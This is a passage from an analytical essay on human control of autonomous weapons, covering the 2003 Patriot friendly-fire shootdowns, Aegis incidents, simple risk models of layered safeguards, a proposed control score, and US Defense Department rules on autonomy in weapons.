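On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that one Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. With each report, the batteries and the command centre became "increasingly confident" that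 the jet was a missile. The command centre ordered a launch, and two interceptors destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley, who read the inquiry documents, gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the final approach and, with no missile to find, homed in on the F/A-18.

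*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a republished NBC News report on the same official summary, partly supports Hawley. It says that the command centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and that soldiers violated the relevant procedures. False tracks were also a known problem. Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot unit, said in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that crews saw nonexistent missiles, and friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as missiles.

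The physicist Theodore Postol suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking the same object could create a "ghost" target. If something like this happened near Karbala, the same interference could have misled both batteries, so the second battery's report may not have been independent confirmation.

### Whether one repair would have been enough

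The inquiries list many causes but mostly do not say whether removing a single one would have saved the aircraft. These answers are therefore partly a matter of judgement:

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Design: narrower classification rules | Probably | Doubtful if the track was false |
| Design: working IFF | Yes | Doubtful if the track was false |
| Design: separate consent before each launch | No, the crew chose to fire | Yes, unless the command centre had consented |
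| Operation: better links between units | Probably | No, the units were already sharing reports |
| Operation: a longer wait before firing | Probably | Possibly |
| Training: practice with false alarms | Possibly | Possibly |

The clearest case of a design problem is the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The British Board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the engagement. The most likely fault was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit, so the crew did not know that their aircraft was not identifying itself as friendly. Repairing that aircraft would not have protected others with similar faults, and the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier exercises.

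Heavy air traffic made even rare failures dangerous. There were about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. A one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake per observation would then be enough to cause two or three shootdowns.

The rules for classifying anti-radiation missiles were the second design fault in the Tornado case. Programmers had based them on the many such missiles in use around the world, so they were broad enough to include a Tornado descending towards its base. The British Board thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. Such rules would probably have saved the aircraft, although the Board did not say exactly which ones would have excluded it.

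In the F/A-18 case, the design problem was that an order to prepare could also make the system fire. Hawley traces this to the automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and identification is harder, yet their automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. A separate "fire" button would have prevented the accidental launch that Hawley describes. It would have helped less if, as the Post's account suggests, the command centre was already convinced and meant to launch.

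The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was operating largely in isolation. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British Board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

The missing link may also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Board also counted the lack of codes as a cause, but loading them might not have helped, because a power failure could have stopped the Tornado from replying in any mode.

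Near Karbala, by contrast, the batteries and the command centre were in contact, which made the mistake worse. As with the reviewers before the Belgrade embassy bombing, better communication helps only if somebody contributes different information, such as the planned route of a returning jet.

A firing doctrine that required the Patriot crew to wait could also have saved the Tornado, without any new equipment. The British Board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if an anti-radiation missile really had been approaching, waiting could have led to the crew's deaths. Planners could have routed returning aircraft away from the batteries, which would have been safer, but the procedures for flying back to the base did not take the Patriots' positions into account.

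The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained by the Army's standard, but it had practised against generic threats and had not practised recognising false alarms. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

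A more sceptical crew would have seen the same symbol and received no IFF reply. Their best reason for doubt would have been that friendly flights outnumbered the ballistic missiles that the batteries engaged by more than 4,000 to one. That might have persuaded them to wait, if doctrine allowed it.

In the F/A-18 case, training could have taught the director that "ready" meant "fire" when the batteries were in automatic mode. Hawley says the director either didn't know they were in that mode or forgot the consequence under pressure. But units had adopted the standby arrangement less than two weeks earlier, so they had little time to practise it.

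The Army's board also recommended a reprimand for the director because he did not abort the interceptors after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight. White's father said the interceptors had reached the jet in less than 10 seconds, which left very little time to reconsider. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### How the inquiries weigh the causes

US Central Command mainly blamed the Tornado's IFF. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. The British Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it criticised the rules. Five of the eight contributory factors it identified concerned the Patriot or the way the US Army used it. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told parliament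 that no single cause was to blame.

The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls in the air defence system as a whole. Identification friend or foe (IFF) was unreliable, air defence units did not share a common picture of the airspace, and the Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

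Hawley looks further back for causes, partly because the general who commissioned his study wanted to know how the Army had got into this situation rather than who had made which mistake. He calls the first cause "undisciplined automation", meaning that developers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators without checking whether people could do it. Tests before the war had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced crews' training and experience. *Machine Failing* (2024) similarly uses the shootdowns to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

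Hawley has a stake in this argument because he warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992 and it ignored him. But the warning exists in writing, and he also blames his own profession. He writes that Army human-factors specialists had assessed the Patriot for some 20 years but failed to raise the alarm as operators went from controlling the weapon to monitoring it.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* puts more weight on the automation itself. It says that automation and the speed of automated action were likely sufficient on their own to cause the Tornado's loss, though other systems might have prevented it. "On their own" seems too strong, since a working IFF would have stopped the engagement.

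Sharkey presents both shootdowns as errors caused by giving people only a short time to veto an attack. This fits the F/A-18 fairly well but fits the Tornado less well, because the British Board says the crew launched the missile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. If so, requiring a person's approval did not prevent the error.

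### What the Army changed

The quickest and most drastic change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, forbade their crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for crews to ask permission. Hawley says the decision effectively took the Patriots out of the war, and that luckily no more missiles came. The Air Force still held this authority when he wrote in 2017.

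The Army then replaced the standby workaround with Weapon Safe, a feature that prevents any engagement until an operator explicitly consents, so an order to prepare launchers no longer fires them. Hawley describes the feature in *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article for Armed Forces Journal. His team was mildly surprised to find that changes like this created a need for more training, because crews had to use the system differently.

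The Army also tested a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, where more people with a wider view of the airspace would decide whether to fire. Its designers had accepted that two people in a van were no longer enough. In a 2006 test of this centre and new software, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. However, the soldiers in the test had not been trained properly either, and Hawley warned that this undermined the test as a measure of the new design.

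By 2017, instructors were training crews on situations like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted the system could be wrong. According to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, later software was also meant to improve identification, use a newer form of IFF and reduce false tracks.

### What Hawley says remained unsolved

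Courses had not become much longer, and most of the new material was added to the old curriculum. Hawley's team had tested a different approach with the Air Defense School, in which expert instructors led crews through deliberate practice on difficult problems. The trial went well. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

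The personnel system made this worse. Hawley estimates that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army usually reassigns them sooner. In 2017 he reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when crews faced unscripted situations they had not practised.

He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its operators are formally allowed to do. But he doubts that training can fully solve the problem, because he thinks it unreasonable to expect people to stay vigilant for hours and then understand an unusual situation within a minute. He would keep the automatic mode, because a crew that had to approve every shot could be overwhelmed by a large missile attack. He wants crews to develop calibrated trust through experience.

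### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy's Aegis is a ship-based air defence system that can do much the same things as a Patriot battery. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two because the Army and Navy manage similar technology in very different ways:

| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each object | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies objects | One automatic mode | Three sets of rules, usable separately or together |
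| The computer picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |

The Navy calls its preset modes "doctrines". One of the three identification doctrines automatically sends identification friend or foe (IFF) requests within a chosen area, another assigns identities to objects, and the third removes likely clutter from the screen. A commander can therefore automate the IFF requests near a busy air route while sailors still judge what each object is.

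The larger difference is in how people use these options. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an object, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Their training stresses that equipment fails. A 1991 Navy manual warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and advises directing other air units to an unidentified contact.

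Following that manual might not have saved the Tornado, however. It also requires the crew to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had received no reply from the aircraft.

The Navy's worst Aegis accident happened on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. There had been intelligence warnings of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before.

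The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the crew misread the Aegis data on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing, and concluded that it was flying at the speed of a fighter and descending towards them. The captain ordered two missiles fired, which destroyed the plane nine miles from the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that one officer was faulted for not adequately checking the information he passed to the captain.

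Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the newspaper's account of the inquiry shows only that the system had the right flight data. Either way, the Vincennes crew drew the wrong conclusion from correct data, almost the opposite of the error in Iraq, where the Patriot crews trusted a system that was wrong. Teaching operators to distrust their equipment would have helped in 2003 but could have made the 1988 mistake more likely.

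The CSET comparison helps explain how an organisation's habits affect its operators, but it can't show which service's approach is safer. It covers very few accidents, and a battery that has to stop ballistic missiles over land has a different job from a ship at sea.

A more recent case is another reason for caution about the Navy's approach. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Super Hornets over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found the incident entirely avoidable. The captain had a poor grasp of what was happening, and his team could not help him regain it.

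The Gettysburg commanded air defence for a carrier group but had been away from the group and returned to the Red Sea only three days before the shootdown. A senior officer quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* named the lack of joint training after the ship's absence as one of the causes.

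## When one level of control can make up for another

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the US military changed the weapon, the rules for firing it and the crews' training. Few forces can improve everything at once. A force whose weapon has a confusing display may hope that training will make up for it, and a force that expects jamming may hope that limits built into the weapon will replace the operator's control. Whether this works depends on which control replaces which, and on which kinds of mistake each one catches.

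### Substitutes and complements

Two controls are *substitutes* if one can replace the other, so that each is worth less once the other is in place. They are *complements* if each is worth more when the other is present. Suppose a loitering munition would wrongly attack ten civilian vehicles in 100 missions if nobody tried to prevent it. A better target profile would avoid 90% of these attacks, and an operator would stop 80% of those that the munition begins:

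| Controls in place | Wrong attacks in 100 missions |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Operator only | 2 |
| Better profile only | 1 |
| Both | 0.2 |

The operator prevents eight wrong attacks if the profile is poor but only 0.8 if it is good, so the operator and a good profile are substitutes. An abort button and training in when to press it are complements, because together they prevent eight wrong attacks but neither prevents any without the other.

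A force may still need both measures even when one can substitute for the other. If the commander will accept no more than 0.5 wrong attacks in 100 missions, neither the operator nor the better profile is enough alone.

Supervision also depends on design, so asking whether one can replace the other is too simple. Designers make the target profile, which can partly replace an operator, but they also make the screen, and an operator can't supervise without a usable one.

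### What each replacement costs

| Replacement | When it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in limits for supervision | The profile is narrow, civilians are absent and little can change after launch | The weapon finds fewer targets, and nobody can correct a mistake |
| Supervision for built-in limits | Alerts are few, the link holds and there is time to judge each one | More staff, and an enemy can remove the control by jamming |
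| Training for a better interface | The screen shows the necessary facts, but awkwardly | Practice for every new operator and after every update |
| A better interface for training | The operator only has to notice a fact, not judge it | Operators may be lost when the display is wrong |
| Command limits for testing | The commander knows the area and what the tests covered | Small areas, short missions and missed targets |
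| Testing for command limits | The battlefield closely resembles the tests | Thousands of trials, and no protection if traffic increases |

Armed forces seldom rely on built-in limits alone. The ICRC reports that many of today's autonomous weapons are fixed in place and most operate away from civilians, but that a human operator still supervises almost all of them in real time, with mines as the main exception.

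One reason to keep the operator is that shrinking the search area also reduces the number of enemy trucks the munition finds. Suppose its software identifies ten enemy trucks and five civilian ones as targets in a large area. An operator who stops 80% of the attacks on civilian trucks and none of those on enemy trucks leaves ten right attacks and one wrong one. Without an operator, the commander can also reduce the wrong attacks to one by cutting the area to a fifth, but if the enemy trucks are evenly spread, the munition then finds only two of them. Searching the other four fifths to find the rest brings the total back to five wrong attacks.

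A smaller area reduces harm by reducing the number of attacks, while an operator reduces the share of attacks that are wrong. A boundary can reduce that share too, but only if the commander knows where the enemy trucks are or can keep civilian traffic away from them.

The law leaves some room for one level of control to make up for another. McFarland suggests that people need only be able to intervene enough to meet their existing duties. If so, they may need to intervene little during an attack in a closed stretch of sea, but a lot during an attack on a road.

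The Royal Air Force once made the opposite replacement. Its Brimstone anti-tank missile originally always searched for targets by itself. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the air force urgently asked for a modified version that let a person select the target with a laser. People could then use the missile where they did not want to rely on automatic targeting.

However, supervision has to be very good to make up for a poor target profile. If the false-match rate rises from 1% to 10%, the operator must catch 90% of the errors to match the better profile with no operator. In general, if a profile is *k* times worse, the operator must catch at least 1 − 1/*k* of the errors. The careful trainee in the earlier simulator exercise caught 85%, which is less than the 90% needed here. A worse profile also produces more alerts, which leaves the operator less time for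 each.

Training can help operators use a confusing display, but it can't give them information the display leaves out. It also helps only the operators who receive it. Suppose untrained operators mistake the weapon's mode in 10% of alerts and trained operators in 2%. If a third of the trained operators leave and their replacements haven't been trained yet, the average rises to nearly 5%. With a clearer display that limited mistakes to 2% of alerts even for untrained operators, the average would stay at 2%.

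Replacing training with a better interface is harder. With a clear mode display, an operator doesn't have to remember what a code means, but deciding whether a vehicle is a bus still takes judgement. In experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, fuller explanations mostly did not help people reject wrong advice, and the Patriot's new Weapon Safe feature increased the need for training.

Command limits can make up for thin testing in a way that is fairly easy to calculate. The upper bound on the false-match rate after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, so a commander who wants at most 0.1 expected false matches per mission needs this limit:

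lookalikes the weapon may examine ≤ 0.1 × *n* ÷ 3

After 30 clean trials, the commander can let the munition examine only one civilian lookalike. After 300 trials the limit is ten, and after 3,000 it is 100. With two lookalikes per square kilometre, those limits correspond to search areas of 0.5, 5 and 50 square kilometres. A force can therefore use a new weapon early with much less risk if the area is very small or contains very few lookalikes.

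This assumes that the trials resembled the mission. If nobody tested the munition in snow, the commander has no error rate for those conditions, and the only safe limit may be not to use it in snow. The boundary needs testing too, because an order to stay within half a square kilometre won't reliably confine the munition if it can't measure its position accurately enough.

Testing can't easily make up for missing command limits. Suppose a weapon has passed 3,000 trials, but a commander uses it beside a motorway where it examines 2,000 civilian trucks. Its false-match rate could still be as high as 0.1%, in which case it would average two false matches. Tests can only measure the error rate per truck, and the commander decides how many trucks the weapon will examine.

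### Checks that share a blind spot

Other controls can make up for a weak one if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the munition's software, an officer at headquarters and the operator each check for civilian vehicles, and each misses 10% of the errors. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of the errors get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three rely on the same faulty sensor data, the second and third checks add almost nothing, and close to 10% of the errors get through.

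Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a certain share of the errors is invisible in the shared data, so no check can find them. The checks miss the other errors independently, at a rate that keeps each check's total at 10%:

| Errors invisible to all three checks | Errors that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 10% | 100 |

Suppose three checks each miss one in ten of the errors they could detect, and only one error in 100 is invisible to all of them. About 11 errors in 1,000 then get through, rather than the 1 that multiplying the miss rates suggests. A fourth such check on the same data would reduce the 11 to about 10.

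A worse check with its own source of information helps much more. In the case where 5% of the errors are invisible, a scout who watches the road directly could replace the officer at headquarters. If the scout misses 30% of the errors, three times as many as the officer, but does so independently of the other two checks, about 16 errors in 1,000 get through instead of 50.

The same gap can weaken every level of control even if no two people look at the same screen. If testers never try the munition in snow, the error rate they give the commander doesn't cover snow, and neither do the exercises that instructors build from the test results. The weapon, the order and the training all appear sound until the first snowy day, when all three fail. Before the Belgrade embassy bombing and the Minab school strike, people at more than one stage of the process had also relied on a map or database that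 was wrong about a building.

Extra checks can also make each reviewer less careful, because each expects the others to catch errors. If three reviewers each independently miss 30% of errors, only 2.7% get past all three, which is still better than one careful reviewer who misses 10%. But if each of the three misses more than about 46%, the one careful reviewer would catch more.

Extra checks also block some attacks on correct targets. If each of three checks wrongly rejects 5% of enemy trucks, the force loses about one in seven of these attacks.

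### Adding control up in a single score

It would be convenient to combine everything in one number. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose such a score for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. They rate a weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state using it understands it, can predict its actions, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit its decisions afterwards. They then add the ratings with different weights:

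score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

The rating for override is 1 if a designated operator can abort at any moment. The rating for time is 0 if an action becomes visible only when it is already irreversible. A weapon gets both ratings if its abort button always works but nobody learns of an attack early enough to press it. If all its other ratings are perfect, that weapon scores 0.90.

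Whether 0.90 is enough depends on two further numbers. One is the chance π that the most doubtful of the weapon's targets is civilian, and the other is the lowest acceptable ratio *R* of military advantage to harm:

pass mark = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/*R*)

With π = 0.85 and *R* = 15, the pass mark is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875, so the weapon that nobody can stop in time passes. If a target is certainly civilian, the pass mark rises to 0.98 and the weapon fails. But a commander should normally treat an object with an 85% chance of being civilian as civilian, so better control over the weapon could hardly make attacking the object lawful.

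A weighted sum treats the five ratings as substitutes, since a high one can make up for a low one. Multiplying the ratings, or taking only the lowest, treats them as complements. The rules rank the same weapons differently:

| Weapon | Weighted sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, but no time to intervene | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect, but override only 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 on all five | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.85 |

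The sum ranks the weapon that nobody can stop first, while the other two rules rank it last. Nayak and colleagues recognise this problem and use the weapon in the second row as their example. They therefore also set a minimum for each rating, here about 0.93 for override and 0.85 for the rest. The weapon with no time to intervene then fails.

With that extra rule, the total is mainly useful for screening out bad weapons, because any weapon below the pass mark must miss at least one of the minimums. But the paper's proposed treaty text lets a state use the total as part of its defence against responsibility for harm, and does not mention the separate minimums. The paper also says that no dimension can be traded away for a higher total, because raising a rating never lowers the total. This doesn't follow, because a gain on one dimension can still outweigh a loss on another. Losing 0.3 on time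 lowers the total by 0.03, and gaining just over 0.1 on override raises it by more than that.

The result also depends on who does the rating. Nayak and colleagues described one hypothetical, well-governed defensive system, which scored 0.91 and passed. When three copies of a language model applied the same criteria, they all scored it between 0.80 and 0.82, which is a fail. The eleven real cyber operations in the paper scored no more than 0.66, and the language models rated them even lower. The method therefore seems better at exposing very poor control than at certifying good control. Its weights are also illustrative rather than measured.

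However, using the minimum score for everything would be too crude. A weapon that is perfect except for half-complete records would get 0.5, the same as one that is mediocre in every way. Poor records don't stop an operator from preventing a mistake, though they make it harder to prevent later ones.

It makes more sense to multiply only the controls that need each other. For a munition, let *p* be the share of wrong attacks that limits prevent before launch. Let *t* be the share of the remaining cases in which the operator has enough time, and *o* the share of those in which the operator decides correctly and the abort works. If these are independent:

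share prevented = 1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *o* × *t*)

With *p* = 0.85, *o* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.90, the controls prevent about 98 of every 100 wrong attacks. If there is never time to intervene, *t* is 0 and the controls prevent 85. The limits can partly replace supervision, but a better operator or button cannot make up for having no time to intervene.

### How much replacement different positions allow

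In Just Security, Trabucco recommends relying more on the earlier levels to offset operators' biases and other limits, and she thinks a commander's constraints can achieve more than a last-minute intervention. Her argument is persuasive for problems people can foresee, such as overload. A commander who launches four munitions instead of twenty gives the operator more time for each. But if a bus arrives after launch, the developers and the commander have already finished their work. Trabucco also regards the operators' functions as unique to them, so her view allows their role to shrink but not to disappear.

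She leaves open which degree of autonomy suits which use. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that, by default, a person must choose the target, either unaided or from several that software suggests. States could agree on exceptions through "if–then" rules based on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming objects and operates somewhere predictable, a person need only supervise it and be able to veto its choices.

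Under this rule, the earlier order to send four loitering munitions against missile boats on the open sea would be forbidden until states had agreed on an exception. An operator watches and can abort, but the munitions are offensive and choose their own targets. The ICRC (2026) would allow supervised attacks on such boats under tight limits, provided there are no civilians in the area, so the order would have to wait until the two fishing boats had left.

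Amoroso and Tamburrini's default protects better against weapons that nobody has thought of yet, because anything states have not agreed to allow stays forbidden. But states would have to negotiate every exception, and some have blocked even the start of treaty negotiations.

The philosopher Steven Umbrello is more willing to do without the operator. He wants military planners to tell designers which aims and legal limits a weapon has to respond to, and designers to tell planners what it can and can't do. If both do this well, he argues, even a weapon that nobody supervises can be under meaningful human control, because the military plan already restricts the weapon much as it restricts a pilot.

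Umbrello is right that design and planning are complements. A commander needs to know the weapon's error rates to set a sensible search area, and a designer needs to know how the force fights to choose useful limits. But designers and planners both do their work before the attack. Umbrello accepts that this is a problem for weapons on the ground, where the scene keeps changing, but it is also a problem for an aircraft that searches a road. And designers who build a weapon around the planners' assumptions may build in the planners' mistakes, which gives the two levels the shared blind spot described above.

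The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), who is not the Army lawyer of the same surname, would prohibit every weapon that a person cannot override after activation. Among weapons that a person can override, he distinguishes three cases:

- The people involved have enough time and information to judge each attack.
- There are too many attackers to judge one by one, but a person can decide whether to start the automatic defence and can stop it at any time.
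- There is a single attacker, civilians are close by, and a person could physically press the button but has no time to make an informed judgement.

He thinks even the last case could be justified if the attacker would otherwise kill a massive number of civilians. That may be right, but it makes his prohibition harder to defend. Nobody can use this weapon's override sensibly, so for the civilians nearby it is practically the same as a forbidden weapon, which has no override. The size of the threat and the commanders' judgement beforehand might justify the attack, but they would support it just as strongly if the weapon had no override.

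The override button has some value because an operator can still shut down a weapon that has obviously gone wrong and prevent further attacks. Seumas Miller finds it very difficult to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. One possible reason, suggested by jamming in Ukraine, is that an override needs a communications link that the enemy may cut.

He is more flexible about design. He thinks a weapon that learns need not be banned if it can't learn during a mission, has little firepower and a short range, and operates far from civilians in pursuit of a very important aim. Together, these conditions make up for the fact that people can't fully predict what the weapon will do.

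The ICRC would ban two groups of autonomous weapons whatever other controls exist: those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives three reasons for banning weapons that target people. They endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Armed groups or criminals might also acquire, modify or misuse them.

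The first reason depends, at least in principle, on how good the controls are. A person who approved each attack could look for raised hands, but the weapon would no longer select and attack people without human intervention, so it would fall outside the ban. The third reason is different because good training and careful orders in the army that first buys a weapon don't restrain whoever captures or copies it. Built-in limits may not help either, since a new owner may be able to remove them. This is probably the best argument that no other level of control can replace a ban.

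For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To show the risk of allowing other targets, it gives the example of a bus that carried soldiers but returned to civilian use before the strike. The bus would still match a perfect target profile and be inside a perfect boundary.

The ICRC allows one substitution, accepting a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism where people can't switch the weapon off. Civilian safety standards are similar. According to the ICRC (2019), standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars require human supervision and deactivation or a fail-safe, as well as predictability, reliability and limits on operation. A fail-safe can therefore replace the person who switches the machine off, but the manufacturer must still meet the other requirements.

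### Who answers for a shared decision

When several people share control, each may be able to say that someone else should have prevented a mistake. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control that apply even when many people and machines stand between a decision and its effect.

*Tracking* requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons. If a bus stops beside the enemy truck, that is a reason not to attack. The system meets the condition if either the munition's software or an operator calls off the attack, and fails it if the attack would go ahead with or without the bus. Tracking therefore allows one level of control to make up for another, provided that some part of the system responds in time.

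*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. This can be hard to achieve because the necessary knowledge may be split between people. An engineer may know how often the munition makes false matches in snow, but not that anyone plans to use it there. The commander may know that it is snowing but have seen only the average false-match rate. Although both are competent, neither understands what the munition is likely to do that day.

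The tracing requirement can also be too easy to meet, because one well-informed designer could be enough even if the commander and the operator understood very little. A safer rule would require the people at each level to understand the part of the risk they are supposed to control.

Much of the worry about blame concerns individuals. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, as Nayak and colleagues point out, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. But compensation from the state does not settle whether an engineer, commander or operator did something wrong.

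Seumas Miller proposes joint responsibility: when analysts, operators and commanders act together, each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the outcome. He would have armed forces write these duties into people's roles in advance, and he would allow punishments to vary with each person's contribution. This is more useful than searching for one culprit when ten people have each made a small mistake. But joint responsibility can become a way of blaming nobody in particular unless armed forces specify who must check what.

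The opposite danger is that one person gets all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

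A force risks creating a moral crumple zone whenever it uses supervision to make up for weak design. The operator becomes the official safeguard against a poor target profile, so every false match that gets through looks like the operator's mistake. The recommended reprimand for the Patriot director, who reportedly had less than ten seconds to abort, may be an example. Seumas Miller's last case largely avoids this unfairness, because he holds the commanders who decided to deploy the weapon responsible for the outcome.

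An operator who had a clear picture of a bus, 20 seconds to act and a working abort button, and who did nothing, is not in a moral crumple zone and deserves a large part of the blame. An investigator can ask whether the operator knew or should have known about the danger, had time to respond and had a control that would have worked. If the answer to any of these is no, the investigator should look at who was supposed to provide the missing information, time or control.

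A force can make a later inquiry easier by recording each decision to replace one control with another when it makes that decision. If a commander drops the requirement for an operator's approval because soldiers have closed the only road, the commander should record that reason in the order, name the person who must keep the road closed, and forbid the munition's use once the road reopens. Investigators could then start with the roadblock instead of the operator, whose approval was not required.

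## How current rules divide the duties of control

An investigator can blame someone for a failed safeguard only if a rule or an order made that person responsible for it. Few rules on autonomous weapons are that specific. The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems comes fairly close, because it gives named offices duties in design, operation and training. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The Lieber Institute in May 2026 and the Arms Control Association in July 2026 still treated the 2023 version as current policy. The directive binds the whole department, but it is an internal order that the department's leaders can rewrite without asking Congress.

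### Duties of designers and testers

The US Department of Defense requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase without a fixed meaning. Its other design requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the area and period the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before it continues. A munition sent to search 4 square kilometres of farmland therefore may not follow a rocket launcher into the town. The driverless ambulance imagined by Hepworth and colleagues, which took a long detour without waiting for an answer, would break this rule if it were a weapon.

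Designers must also protect the weapon against tampering and hacking, and use technology and data that the relevant staff can audit and explain. The screen has to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform by itself. Such a display might have helped the Patriot director who, in Hawley's account, ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that they would then fire.

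The interface only has to be understandable to *trained* operators, so whether it meets the requirement depends on how much training they have had. An armed service could meet the requirement with a confusing interface and a long course. If it later shortened the course, the same interface might no longer meet the requirement.

Testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and the service must keep watching for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests. The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean never attacking. That caveat is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless. But a team that has run 300 trials without a failure, and so can rule out a failure rate above about 1%, cannot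 tell from the directive whether 1% is acceptable. The department makes its research chief responsible for overseeing work on minimum reliability thresholds but does not specify any.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the head of research before development and the head of acquisition before fielding.

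Before development, the officials mostly examine the design and the plans for testing it. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon, its interface, its doctrine and its training have together been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. A service is therefore supposed to develop the training before it fields the weapon.

Four groups of weapons do not need this approval:

| Exempt group | Example |
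|---|---|
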